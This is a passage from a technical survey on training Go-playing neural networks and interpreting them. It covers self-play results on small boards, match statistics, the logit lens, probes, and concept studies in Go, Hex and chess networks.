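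nitishpandey04 trained the 5×5 network described earlier for 100 iterations on an RTX 5060 Ti, a consumer GPU. The loss fell from about 2.30 to 0.76, and eight candidates won promotion. The policy part fell from about 2.0 to 0.60 and the value part from about 0.30 to 0.16.

That value loss does not show that the network can judge a position. With the komi of 3.5 used here, Black wins about 97% of the trained network's games against itself. On such games, a value head that ignored the stones and always predicted +0.94 with Black to move and −0.94 with White to move would have an average loss of only 0.12, if the loss is AlphaGo Zero's squared error. The network could learn to do this because one of its inputs gives the colour to move. White may have won more often in the training games, which came from earlier networks, but anyone interpreting this value head should still first check that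 its output changes with the stones.

The handicap experiment measured Black's advantage by giving both players the same weights but different amounts of search. White used 64 simulations per move, and nitishpandey04 ran 48 games at each setting for Black. Black broke even with about two simulations per move. It lost most games only when limited to one, which amounts to playing without look-ahead.

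Doubling White's search to 128 simulations raised the number of simulations Black needed to win half the games only from about 2 to about 3, but it raised the number Black needed for an even average score from about 6 to about 20. nitishpandey04 concludes that deeper search mostly made White lose by less. With 48 games, a 50% result has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 64%, so the shift from 2 to 3 could be chance.

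Testing only Black's side would have made a player with two simulations look as strong as one with 64. Alternating colours removes this bias, but the test is still insensitive to differences in strength. A network that wins 97% of its games as Black and 10% as White against a clearly weaker opponent scores 53.5% overall, which would fail AlphaGo Zero's 55% promotion test. Even a candidate that won every game as Black would need to win more than 10% as White to pass. If the 5×5 program uses a similar threshold, this may help explain why it promoted only eight candidates.

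Reporting results separately for each colour shows the imbalance. Starting test games from a more balanced position, or comparing average scores, makes a difference in strength easier to detect.

### AutoGo

Eric Jang's *AutoGo* (2026) is a Go program and an experiment in using AI agents for research. Jang had a $10,000 computing grant and, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, spent about $4,000 on exploratory work and $3,000 on the final training run.

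Jang reports that AutoGo's best network won 77% of 104 games on the 19×19 board in April 2026 against a recent KataGo release with 40 blocks and 768 channels. AutoGo won at nearly the same rate with both colours, taking 42 of 55 games as Black and 38 of 49 as White. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 68% to 84%, or a lead of about 130 to 290 Elo. The repository gives no search budget for either side, so the result does not establish which program is stronger given equal computing time.

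The AutoGo website describes the network as trained from self-play, but Jang said on the podcast that the strong version had trained against KataGo. Jang was still checking at the time whether the program could reach that level from scratch. Its cost therefore can't be compared with AlphaGo Zero's or KataGo's, because those programs had no strong opponent to learn from.

Training against KataGo also makes the win rate harder to interpret. Other researchers have trained programs to exploit specific weaknesses in KataGo, and *Analysing KataGo* notes that these programs won more than 97% of games even when KataGo used some search. Matches against other strong programs would help show how much of AutoGo's advantage is general skill.

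Jang mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as coding agents. Given a description of an experiment, they wrote the code, ran it, plotted the results and suggested explanations. They were good at tuning settings but weaker at choosing the next experiment or abandoning an approach that wasn't working. Jang often had to notice that something was wrong before an agent could find the bug.

Claude ran the training loop one iteration at a time and stopped when training became unstable, and this arrangement worked well. Jang also recommends starting by alternating between generating games and training, because errors are much harder to trace when both happen at once.

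Several of KataGo's methods seemed less important in Jang's experiments. Varying the number of simulations made little difference, and a network that learned from KataGo did not need the extra training targets. These are informal impressions, and a network trained from scratch may still need the same methods.

Jang found 9×9 games useful for teaching the value head to judge endgames before moving to the full board. About 50,000 random games on a small board were enough to train a fairly good value function.

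### Measuring strength in matches

A match result should come with an error range. If a player wins a share p of its games, its estimated Elo lead is 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)). KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo with 1,600 simulations per move, which Wu reports as a lead of 69 ± 36 Elo. Halving that error would take four times as many games. KataGo also won two 400-game matches at equal thinking time, with 246 and 254 wins.

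The calculation assumes that the games are independent. With a temperature near 0 and no other source of randomness, two programs can keep playing the same game, so 400 results may contain very little information. In the tournament used to rate KataGo, Wu varied the games by using a temperature of 0.2 for the first 20 turns.

Elo ratings can also mislead because they reduce strength to a single number. On 7×7, each round of training produced a network that clearly beat the previous best, and this seemed to continue without end even though the style of play had stopped changing. When Morandin and colleagues matched networks from different rounds, they found cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. They switched to testing each new network with 100 games against each of the same 15 opponents.

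Researchers who plan to interpret the weights should also test the raw network, because a long search can hide many of its mistakes.

### Comparing play with exact solutions

A solved position can be used to check whether a move is correct, which a match can't do because it shows only which player is better. According to *5x5 Go*, a blog post by someone training an AlphaZero-style program, van der Werf and colleagues solved the 5×5 board with a search that took about a day. Black's best first move is C3, the centre, which wins the whole board. If Black starts at C2 instead, Black wins by three points with perfect play, so C2 is a better opening for testing a network.

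The best line from C2 begins with White at C3 and Black at D3:

```
     A B C D E
 5   . . . . .
 4   . . . . .
 3   . . O X .
 2   . . X . .
 1   . . . . .
```

In the published solution, White plays the fourth move of the game at D2, cutting between the Black stones. *Revisiting 5x5 through the lens of KataGo* reports that KataGo rated B3 and its mirror image, C4, as 1.5 points better for White. This must be wrong, because White cannot do better than lose by three from here. When the blog's author made KataGo play B3, Black won by only one point, which seemed to contradict the solution, but the author later found a line in which Black still wins by three. B3 may therefore be as good as D2. If so, KataGo misjudged the score, but its choice of move would not have lost White any points.

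KataGo also preferred the wrong sixth move at first, but changed to the right one after a longer search. The author attributes this to KataGo not having really trained on boards this small.

The author's own program found the cut at D2 and at one stage estimated the result as a Black win by two to three points, close to the correct value. In the next iteration it switched to C4, estimating a White win by about one point. It had apparently missed Black's strong reply at E2. A checkpoint can therefore do worse than the previous one on a position with a known answer. Another post in the series, also called *5x5 Go*, gives the number of legal 5×5 positions as 414,295,148,741, so even on this small board a test set can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

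Exact answers also exist for some endgames on larger boards. *Analysing KataGo* used 22 problems in which White can win by half a point with perfect play, and 126 positions from perfectly played games. It tested a network of 6 blocks and 96 channels and one of 18 blocks and 384 channels, and counted how often they chose a winning move:

| Network | 22 problems | 126 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, no search | 40% | 78% |
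| 6 blocks, 100 simulations | 44% | 84% |
| 18 blocks, no search | 58% | 94% |
| 18 blocks, 100 simulations | 74% | 98% |

The 126 positions were easier, partly because many had several winning moves. With 500 simulations, the larger network won 90.8% of the games it started from these positions against the perfect solver.

The larger network's success rate rose at first and then fell as the researchers increased the search towards 102,400 simulations. In one problem, KataGo chose a winning move after 1,600 simulations but switched to a losing one when it searched longer. It gave winning and losing moves similarly high chances of success, so more search could not reliably distinguish them. These problems are deliberately difficult and decided by half a point, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary games.

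### Common failures and their signs

If one colour wins almost every self-play game, the komi may be unfair for that board, or the program may have a sign error in its values. Comparing the results with the known outcome on a solved board helps distinguish the two. On 5×5 with a komi of 3.5, Black should win nearly always, so an even split between strong players would be suspicious.

Scoring and ko errors often show up as games with a surprising winner. Jang found a scoring bug involving stones trapped inside the opponent's territory. In the 5×5 analysis, one line of play ended in a double ko whose result depended on the ko rule, and under KataGo's training rules the game had no result. A builder can catch many such errors before training by writing tests from finished positions scored by hand, including captures, kos and dead stones.

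To detect a narrow opening repertoire, count the different positions that occur after, say, the first six moves. If nearly all games share the same opening, the network learns little about anything else. For the 9×9 runs, Morandin and colleagues searched the first position more deeply, and in the second run they limited any one move to 75% of the visits. KataGo plays a few random opening moves in each game and starts about 5% of games with an unusual move.

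If the loss falls but the network doesn't get stronger, the training games may have become easier to predict, which happens when openings become less varied or one colour wins more often. Regular matches against a fixed panel of opponents reveal this problem. They also reveal unusually weak checkpoints. In SAI's first 9×9 run, for example, strength occasionally dropped sharply but recovered almost immediately.

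## Reading the weights and activations directly

The easiest way to start reading a policy-value network's weights is to work backwards from its two heads, because their outputs have known meanings. Haoxing Du took this approach in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, which studies Leela Zero's 19×19 network with 40 blocks and 256 channels. All of Du's findings below come from that one network, run without search.

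### Working backwards from the policy head

Du plotted the weights of the policy head's fully connected layer and found that each move's logit depends almost entirely on two numbers, the ones that represent that move in the two grids feeding the layer. Each grid is therefore already close to a map of the policy. The layer has 722 × 362 = 261,364 weights, connecting every point of both grids to every move, but almost all of them have little effect. Du sees this as one of several signs that the network uses its parameters inefficiently.

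Each grid is a weighted sum of the 256 channels, so the next step is to find the largest weights. Channel 166 has the largest positive weight in one grid, and channel 24 has the largest in the other. Channels with positive weights generally highlight good moves, and those with negative weights mark illegal ones. Channel 166 looks much like the final policy when plotted for a real position.

Anyone repeating this on another network should multiply each weight by the channel's typical activation before ranking the channels, because a large weight has little effect when its channel is nearly always zero.

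### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the final output head to an intermediate layer to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* describes this as treating the intermediate activation "as if it were the finished product".

It works because the residual blocks' corrections build up a running total, often called the residual stream. Suppose there are only two legal moves, A and B, and the policy head uses one channel's value at each point as the logit:

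| After | Change at A | Total at A | Change at B | Total at B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | | 0.5 | | 0.8 | 43% |
| Block 1 | +0.4 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 55% |
| Block 2 | +0.6 | 1.5 | +0.1 | 0.8 | 67% |
| Block 3 | +0.5 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 82% |

The last row is the network's real output. The other three come from the logit lens, which applies the final head to earlier layers. In a plain stack of convolutions, this would usually produce nonsense.

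This method had already given readable results on language models, and it also gives them on Leela Zero. Leela Zero applies a ReLU after every addition, which might have scrambled the running total, but the results are still readable. Du numbers the blocks from 0 to 39, and the shape of the board is recognisable even at layer 0. By about layer 10, the moves that stand out are nearly the same as those the final policy rates highest. The output is still noisy, though, and as a whole it resembles the final policy only after layer 30. Du measured this trend with KL divergence, averaged over 50 positions from real games.

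Channel 166 follows the policy through the whole network. After the first block, it is already active only at empty points. To compare it with the policy, Du had to choose a scale for each layer, because multiplying logits by a constant changes the probabilities. In the earlier example, doubling the logits of 2, 1 and 0 raises the top move's probability from 67% to 87%. Du used the scale that brought the channel closest to the policy. As a control, Du also compared the average of all 256 channels with the policy and chose its scale in the same way.

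Other channels keep a map of one player's stones from the first block to the last. Most channels represent the same thing for many layers, but some switch to representing something else partway through. A block can clear a channel by adding a large negative number, so that the ReLU outputs zero. A label such as "the atari channel" should therefore state the layers where it applies.

The lens shows only what the final head can read. If its output at layer 15 is vague, the network may not have selected a move yet, or it may hold the information in channels that the head ignores. Du found, for instance, that the network evaluates a ladder within the first five blocks, long before the lens output resembles the final policy.

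Resemblance to the final policy is also an imperfect measure, because an early layer could favour a different but equally good move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) uses a more direct test on a 15-layer chess transformer from the Leela Chess Zero project. The researchers made a separate player from the lens output at the input and at each layer, then had these players compete in a round-robin tournament and solve tactical puzzles. The same test would take little compute on a small Go network.

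### Passing and the top edge

Each move on the board has its own point in the activations, but passing does not. Du found where the network keeps this information by plotting the weights that produce the pass logit. They draw mainly on the top row of the grid led by channel 24. To free that row, everything else in the grid sits one row lower than it does on the board. Reduced to five rows, the arrangement looks like this:

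| Row of the grid | Grid led by channel 166 | Grid led by channel 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | moves on row 5 | passing |
| Second | moves on row 4 | moves on row 5 |
| Third | moves on row 3 | moves on row 4 |
| Fourth | moves on row 2 | moves on row 3 |
| Bottom | moves on row 1 | moves on row 2 |

The shift begins in the trunk, where channel 24 of the last block looks like a copy of channel 166 shifted down by one row. The fully connected layer shifts it back up. The shifted grid has no place for moves on the bottom row, so their logits have to come from the unshifted grid.

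The unshifted grid also contributes slightly to the pass logit, and its third row from the bottom contributes the most. Du therefore predicted that the probability of passing would rise when the network's favourite moves lie on that row, even though passing is no better than before. Du constructed such a position and compared it with three rotated copies. The four positions are equivalent in Go, and the network gave nearly the same policy for all of them, but the pass probability was two to three times higher in the predicted orientation, an increase of about 0.7 to 1.1 in the pass logit.

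Watching the network play would have led few people to look for this flaw, and the random rotations in AlphaGo Zero's search would tend to hide it. The test used a single, fairly artificial set of positions, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary games. The evidence for the top row's role is stronger, because the pass logit is a plain weighted sum whose weights can be read directly.

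An edge is a reasonable place for information about the whole board, since moves on the outermost line are less common than on most others. But moves in the corners are even less common, and Du could not explain why the network did not use those instead. It is also unknown how the earlier layers compute whether passing is a good move.

### The value checkerboard

The value head ends by taking a weighted sum of 256 hidden numbers and applying tanh, which preserves the sum's sign. ReLU keeps each hidden number at zero or above, so one with a positive weight can only raise the value, and one with a negative weight can only lower it. Du found six positive weights and 49 negative ones. The other 201 are smaller than 0.0000001 in magnitude, so most of this layer has almost no effect on the value.

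All 55 active features read the same 19×19 grid, which Du calls the value board. The points that feed the positive features form a checkerboard, and so do the points that feed the negative ones, one column over. In idealised form, a corner of the board looks like this:

```
 +  −  +  −  +  −
 −  +  −  +  −  +
 +  −  +  −  +  −
 −  +  −  +  −  +
```

High numbers on the plus points push the prediction towards a win for the player to move, and those on the minus points push it towards a loss. A plus sign therefore does not indicate who owns that point. Someone who saw only the activations could easily mistake the pattern for noise.

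ReLU may explain why the network needs two sets of points, because it keeps the value board at zero or above, so a single grid has to hold evidence of winning and evidence of losing in different places. It does not explain why the two sets form a checkerboard, since the network could have used the left and right halves of the board, or the top and bottom.

Checkerboard patterns are a common flaw in networks that generate images. In 2016, Odena and colleagues traced them to strided convolutions, whose filters move more than one point at a time and so cover some points more often than others. Leela Zero has no strided convolutions or pooling layers, and Du knew of no earlier case of checkerboards in a network without either. Their cause in Leela Zero is still unexplained. It is also unclear how the trunk encodes its evaluation in the value board, which draws on many channels more evenly than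 the policy grids do.

### Territory in a network that only predicted moves

David Wu's activation pictures from 2017, made before KataGo, come from a much smaller network. It had roughly 250,000 weights, played on the 19×19 board, and learned only to predict the next move in human games. Near its output, Wu added 16 channels that fed an early version of KataGo's global pooling. Wu then plotted the channels before this pooling step and could interpret most of them:

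| What the channels responded to | Number |
|---|---|
| The last move or the one before it | 5 |
| The stage of the game | 4 |
| Urgent areas, such as weak groups and close fights | 4 |
| Areas that one player controlled | 2 |
| A ko worth fighting over | 1 |

Wu could see that the first five differed from one another but not what they were for.

A later network with about 3 million weights had a channel that roughly mapped both players' territory. In one published picture, the channel marks a White group in the upper right as dead, which makes the picture more convincing because a map based only on the nearest stones would have given that area to White. The network probably learned the map because human players take more risks when they are behind, so an estimate of who is ahead helps predict their moves.

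There is better evidence that the network uses the ko channel. Just after a ko capture, the network suggested a threat on a distant part of the board that it did not suggest without the ko. Some of these threats were too far from the ko for the convolutions to connect the two easily, so the information probably travelled through the pooled channels. When Wu trained a larger network without the pooling step, its loss was about 0.04 higher early in training, meaning that it gave the human move about 4% less probability on average. That result covers all 16 channels together, so it gives little evidence about the territory channels in particular.

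Away from the ko, the same channel was covered in checkerboard-like patterns. Wu thought they reflected the shapes the detector was sensitive to. It is not known whether they are related to Leela Zero's checkerboards.

### Finding the stones that matter

Another group of methods marks the parts of the input that affect a move. Pang and Ito (2021), in *Visualizing and Understanding Policy Networks of Computer Go*, borrowed several from image recognition. They visualised the intermediate layers of Go policy networks, partly to see what changes during training. They also covered parts of the board and measured how the prediction changed, which identified the areas that mattered for the next move.

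Pang and Ito first presented this work in 2018 and later added a method called Grad-CAM, which calculates a similar map from the activations:

```
map(point) = ReLU( Σ w(k) × activation(k, point) )
```

Here w(k) is the average gradient of the chosen move's score with respect to channel k. The map is high where channels that support the move are active, and Pang and Ito laid it over the board to explain the move. Mandai and Kaneko tested two related methods on Go. Saliency maps show the gradient for each input point, and SmoothGrad averages these maps over noisy copies of the input.

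These methods identify important stones but don't show what the network computes from them. They also suit photographs better than Go, because a partly covered dog is still recognisable as a dog, while removing one stone can change which moves are legal. In the first 5×5 example, White captures the Black stone at B3 by playing C3. If a researcher removes the White stone at B2, B3 gains a second liberty and C3 becomes suicide. The probability of C3 should fall sharply, and the map would correctly mark B2 as important. But the map would look the same whether the network counts liberties or has memorised that shape.

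Another weakness of Grad-CAM here is that it averages each channel's gradient over the whole board. This makes sense for detecting whether a dog appears anywhere in a picture, but a Go move belongs to a particular point. A channel may support the move at one place on the board and count against it at another, so its gradients can cancel out in the average.

### Networks for 9×9 and smaller boards

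Researchers have published very little of this kind on networks trained for boards of 9×9 or smaller. The nearest case is a 9×9 network whose weights were set by code instead of training. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the rules of Go and an empty network with six hidden layers of 512 units. Claude wrote code that filled in the 1.48 million weights without running the network. This network won between 85% and 94% of its games against each of three networks trained by self-play. Those opponents were weak; a simple program that captures when it can and otherwise plays almost at random won 42% of its games against the largest.

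Kundu used the trained networks only as opponents and did not examine their internals. Researchers could still use the written network to test whether an interpretability method recovers its design, because the code that generated its weights shows what they are meant to do. The logit lens would not suit this test, since the network has no residual connections.

Kundu also asked Claude to read the weights of networks trained for other tasks. It identified three of four Atari games, with 14 of 20 attempts correct, and recognised all ten untrained networks. It did worse on questions about training data. Three language models had been trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English, but Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. This suggests that a plausible description of a network can come from prior expectations rather than the weights, a risk that human readers of weights also face.

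The 5×5 network described earlier would be a good place to repeat Du's analysis. Its policy head has only 128 filter weights and about 1,300 weights in the fully connected layer, few enough to print on a couple of pages. The logit lens would apply at five points, after the first convolution and after each block.

Du's findings raise two questions about the 5×5 network: whether it also stores information about passing in the top row, and whether it also has the checkerboard. The top row is a fifth of a 5×5 board but only a nineteenth of the full board, so using it this way would leave the smaller network proportionally much less room for other information. If the checkerboard is a way of fitting two kinds of evidence into a single grid, it should be less useful in the 5×5 network, whose value head has eight grids where Leela Zero's has one.

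### What a picture of a channel cannot prove

Leela Zero's trunk produces 256 channels after each of 40 blocks, or 10,240 activation maps for every position. With so many, some will resemble almost any concept by chance. A researcher can guard against this by choosing a channel on one set of positions and testing it on another. Probes make such tests systematic. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) used them with 10,000 annotated Go games.

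An untrained network is also a useful control. Convolutions keep information near the point it came from, and residual connections carry it forward, so even random weights can produce channels in which the stones are clearly visible. A pattern in the trained network's channels can be the result of training only if it is missing from the untrained network's channels.

A channel may also respond to several unrelated patterns, which *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives as a reason for splitting activations into more specific features. This may be less of a problem in small convolutional networks that play games. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tried sparse autoencoders on a 32-channel network that solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Every interpretable feature the autoencoders found was already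 present in a single channel, and the channels matched the network's actions slightly better than the extracted features did. Leela Zero's persistent channels suggest something similar, but nobody has compared channels with autoencoder features in a Go network.

Even a channel with an accurate label may have no effect on the network's move. Du found channels in Leela Zero that seemed to show a ladder being played out, which would have been evidence of look-ahead. Causal tests showed that these channels did not affect the network's choice of the ladder move.

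*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) uses an intervention to support its interpretation of a Sokoban network. The researchers identified channels that appeared to hold planned box movements. On a large 40×40 level, the activity in these channels faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed. When the researchers changed the weights so that the activity spread further, the network solved the level.

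## Testing for Go concepts with probes and stone interactions

Anyone who looks through 10,240 channel maps for a familiar Go concept will probably find one that fits by chance. Researchers can instead test for a chosen concept by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the network's activations, while keeping the network's weights fixed. If the probe also works on positions left out of its training, the activations contain information about the concept in an easily readable form.

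A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. For a yes-or-no concept, one more step turns the sum into a probability:

```
probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + ... + b)))
```

Researchers keep the probe this simple because a more powerful classifier could itself learn to compute the concept from the stones, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

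### An illustration: stones in atari on a 9×9 board

Suppose a researcher tests whether a 9×9 network with four blocks of 64 channels represents "this group has one liberty". The procedure below is illustrative, and the scores after it are invented.

1. Label each stone with a program that counts its group's liberties.
2. Take positions from self-play games. Put each game entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, because successive positions in a game are nearly identical.
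3. Select equal numbers of stones in atari and not in atari, with similar group sizes in both classes.
4. Run the network on each position and record the 64 activations at the stone's point, after the first convolution and after each block.
5. Train a separate probe for each of these five layers, and measure its accuracy on the test games.

A group with one liberty is a convenient case because its literal liberty count matches the number of moves needed to capture it. An expert player who commented on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggested that eyes might be even easier, because an eye is either there or not and a network only has to count to two.

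The researcher should train one probe for the stones of the player to move and another for the opponent's, because the network's input separates them the same way. *How GPT learns layer by layer* recounts that labeling discs this way made linear probes work on Othello-GPT.

The invented results might look like this:

| What the probe reads | Lone stones | Groups of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, at the stone and its four neighbours | 100% | 62% |
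| Untrained network, block 4 | 97% | 66% |
| Trained network, block 1 | 100% | 71% |
| Trained network, block 4 | 100% | 95% |
| Trained network, block 4, shuffled labels | 50% | 50% |

The perfect score on lone stones is not evidence that the network learned anything about liberties, because a probe can count the empty points next to a lone stone directly from the board. The liberties of a larger group may be several points away from a given stone, so the 95% score in the last block suggests that the network learned in training to gather this information.

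The limited reach of convolutions also provides a way to check the experiment's code and data. Suppose Black has stones from A1 to H1, the corner point next to H1 is empty, and White holds every point above the black stones except possibly H2. Black has one liberty if White holds H2 and two if H2 is empty. H2 is seven columns from A1. Activations at A1 can depend on points up to five away after block 2 and seven away after block 3, so no probe at A1 can distinguish the two boards before block 3. If one appears to, the code or the data contains an error.

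### What the baselines rule out

Probing an untrained network shows how much of a probe's score comes from the architecture. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes an Othello result in which a small nonlinear probe recovered more than 98% of the board from a trained model's middle layers but failed on a randomly initialised model. The contrast should be smaller in a Go network, where a probe can still read the stones even when the weights are random.

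Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how much it can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this kind of comparison for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, where they call a task with random labels a control task. Barez and colleagues define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which would be 95 − 50 = 45 percentage points in the invented example. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective at identifying parts of speech than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy.

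One shuffle is not enough, because some random labellings are easier to predict than others. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026) reports 999 shuffles for probes on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It scores the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random example with the concept than to one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores with shuffled labels averaged 0.50, but the highest was 0.61, so a score of 0.60 with the real labels would mean little in that experiment.

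The expected control score also depends on how common each answer is. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes scored about 24% and 18% with shuffled labels on two tasks with more than two answers, and at least 94% with real labels.

Selectivity can penalize a network for representing its inputs clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a control task that gave every distinct word a random part of speech. Accuracy on this task fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one, so the trained model's activations had been helping the probe learn the random labels, presumably by identifying the words clearly. The Go equivalent would give every local pattern of stones a random label. A network that represented those patterns clearly would then get a higher control score and a lower selectivity.

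### Thirty Go terms in two 19×19 networks

Nobody has an exact rule for sente (the initiative) or good shape. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Nicholas Tomlin, Andre He and Dan Klein took labels for such ideas from human comments. They collected about 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games move by move. They used the 9,524 games on the 19×19 board, which have 458,182 comments in total.

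Tomlin and colleagues labeled each position by whether its comment contained each of the 30 most common Go terms. They also wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board. They trained probes on the raw board and on every layer of two networks. One was ELF OpenGo, which learned from self-play. The other learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at 1 kyu, one step below the dan grades.

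The probes for the rule-based features had an average AUC of 0.96 on the imitation network and 0.98 on ELF OpenGo, taking the best layer for each feature. For the comment words the averages were 0.68 and 0.70. Some of the individual scores were:

| Word in the comment | Meaning | Imitation | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | attack on a corner approach | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| joseki | standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
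| ko | repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| wall | stones in a row | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| eye | surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| overplay | overly aggressive move | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| cut | move that separates groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The probe for "atari" has to predict what a reviewer would write, which is harder than detecting atari on the board. Reviewers often leave an obvious atari unmentioned, and they discuss others that never occurred in the game. The probe's score of 0.73 therefore does not mean that ELF OpenGo is poor at detecting atari.

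The rule-based features were easiest to decode from early layers, and most of the words from middle to late layers. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that the words describe higher-level abstractions. But walls, eyes and cuts appear in both sets of labels, which suggests a more specific explanation. An early layer can represent that a wall exists, while a reviewer tends to mention a wall when it matters to the game, and judging that may take more layers.

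The ladder was the hardest of the four rule-based features in both networks. The rule marks a move that extends a group in atari and leaves it with exactly two liberties. It doesn't check whether the ladder works, so the result doesn't show whether either network could find a ladder breaker.

As controls, the study included 60 ordinary words and an untrained copy of the imitation network. The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the ordinary words, and easier to predict from the trained network than from the untrained one. But the ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.89 on ELF OpenGo, higher than every Go term except "pincer". Tomlin and colleagues attribute high scores for ordinary words to correlations with Go concepts. Correlations may also raise the scores of the best Go terms. Pincers and joseki occur mostly in the opening, so a probe could predict them fairly well by estimating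 how many stones are on the board. Comparing only positions with similar move numbers would test this.

Differences between the two networks are also hard to interpret. The imitation network receives liberty counts and ko information as input, while ELF OpenGo receives recent positions. This may explain the gap for "ko", but not the one for "overplay". Tomlin and colleagues think the "overplay" gap might reflect ELF OpenGo's greater strength.

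### Hex: comparing what the network represents with what it plays

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined probes with tests of play to find out whether a network also uses the concepts it represents. The network had eight layers of 512 neurons and was trained by AlphaZero's method to play 9×9 Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. Pieces are never captured and the game cannot end in a draw.

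The study covered nine concepts. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the player takes the other and the pieces connect. Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each concept. The negative examples contain the same pieces as the positive ones but with the pattern scattered, so a probe can't succeed by counting pieces.

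The control in the Hex study moves every cell to a new location, using the same rearrangement for every board, and leaves the labels unchanged. The boards still contain all the information, but the patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. If a probe does much better on the real boards, the network must treat real Hex patterns differently than rearranged ones.

The tests of play used 100 boards per concept, and on each board the program had to use the concept or lose. In a bridge test, for example, the opponent intrudes on a bridge that the program needs for its winning chain. By the end of training, the program passed the tests for all seven concepts that help a player connect.

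The other two concepts describe cells that are not worth filling. A dead cell cannot affect the result whichever player takes it, and a captured cell effectively belongs to one player already. The trained program still wasted moves on such cells in 25% of the tests. The probes had lower selectivity for these concepts than for the others, so the representation was weak, and the wasted moves are not clear evidence that the network represents a concept without using it.

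Training also does little to discourage such moves, because it rewards winning but not winning quickly. From one position that was already won, the program made unnecessary moves in 49 of 100 continuations. When it fails a test of play, the network may lack the concept, or the concept may make no difference to the result. The tests for the seven helpful concepts are more informative because they use boards on which a wrong move loses, which makes it possible to distinguish these explanations.

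Lovering and colleagues also compared about 20 checkpoints. Play improved first, roughly halfway through training, and the search began passing the tests before the policy head did. The probe scores rose later. This suggests that the search finds a concept by trying moves, and the network learns to represent it by imitating the search.

The order depends partly on the measure. They counted a concept as improving once its score had risen 5% above its starting level, and a probe that already scores well on a barely trained network has less room to improve by that much. Two ladder concepts were easy to probe from the start, perhaps because they occur only along the edges and have few possible configurations.

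Concepts were clearest in the final layers when they offered an immediate win, and in the middle layers when the position was less settled. Networks with two and four layers showed the same tendency. The timing may not carry over to Go, because a Go network has built-in information about which points are adjacent. The Hex network's layers are not convolutional, so it had to learn this, and it had nearly done so only by the 15th of 20 checkpoints.

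The experiments took about 24 hours in total on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, so repeating the design on a 9×9 Go network would take little compute.

### When and where chess concepts appear

The most detailed map of this kind is of AlphaZero's chess network. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed all 20 of the network's blocks, each with 256 channels, across a million training steps. Many of their concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and they wrote 116 more themselves.

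Every checkpoint was probed on the same positions from human games, so a change in a probe's score has to come from the network. A Go version of this experiment should also keep the positions fixed, because self-play games change as the network improves and a concept may become more common in them.

Each block has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations, and McGrath and colleagues had at most 100,000 training positions per concept, so they added a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. For concepts with a numerical value, they report r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. As controls, they trained probes on the raw input and probes to predict random numbers.

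Probes began to predict many concepts better at around 32,000 steps, about 3% of the way through training. The network's choice of openings also changed quickly in this period. By 64,000 steps, probes from block 10 onwards predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75. A second training run gave very similar results, so the timing is unlikely to be due to one particular set of starting weights.

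In well-trained networks, the probe scores for threats and for the difference in piece counts peaked in early blocks and then fell sharply. The network may use this information for further calculations and then discard it, or keep it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A study that probed only the last layer would miss these concepts.

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish uses its search to resolve such exchanges, so its evaluation function can ignore them, but the AlphaZero network apparently takes them into account. These errors came from a real difference between the two programs, which average accuracy alone would not have revealed.

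A low score is harder to interpret. If a channel is active wherever a queen can be captured, a probe with few non-zero weights might use only the squares where this happens most often and miss the others, even though the channel marks them all. The same could easily happen with atari in Go. The 9×9 illustration avoids this problem by using the same 64 weights at every point.

A high score doesn't prove that the network represents the concept, because the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with it. Testing on held-out positions doesn't rule this out if the two also occur together there. Editing the board might separate them, but McGrath and colleagues point out that in chess, changing one fact about a position usually changes several others. Changing the activations, as in activation patching, tests more directly whether the network uses the information, though the altered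 activations may be unlike any the network normally produces.

### Dividing an evaluation among the stones

Another group of methods divides the value head's output among the stones on the board instead of testing for named concepts.

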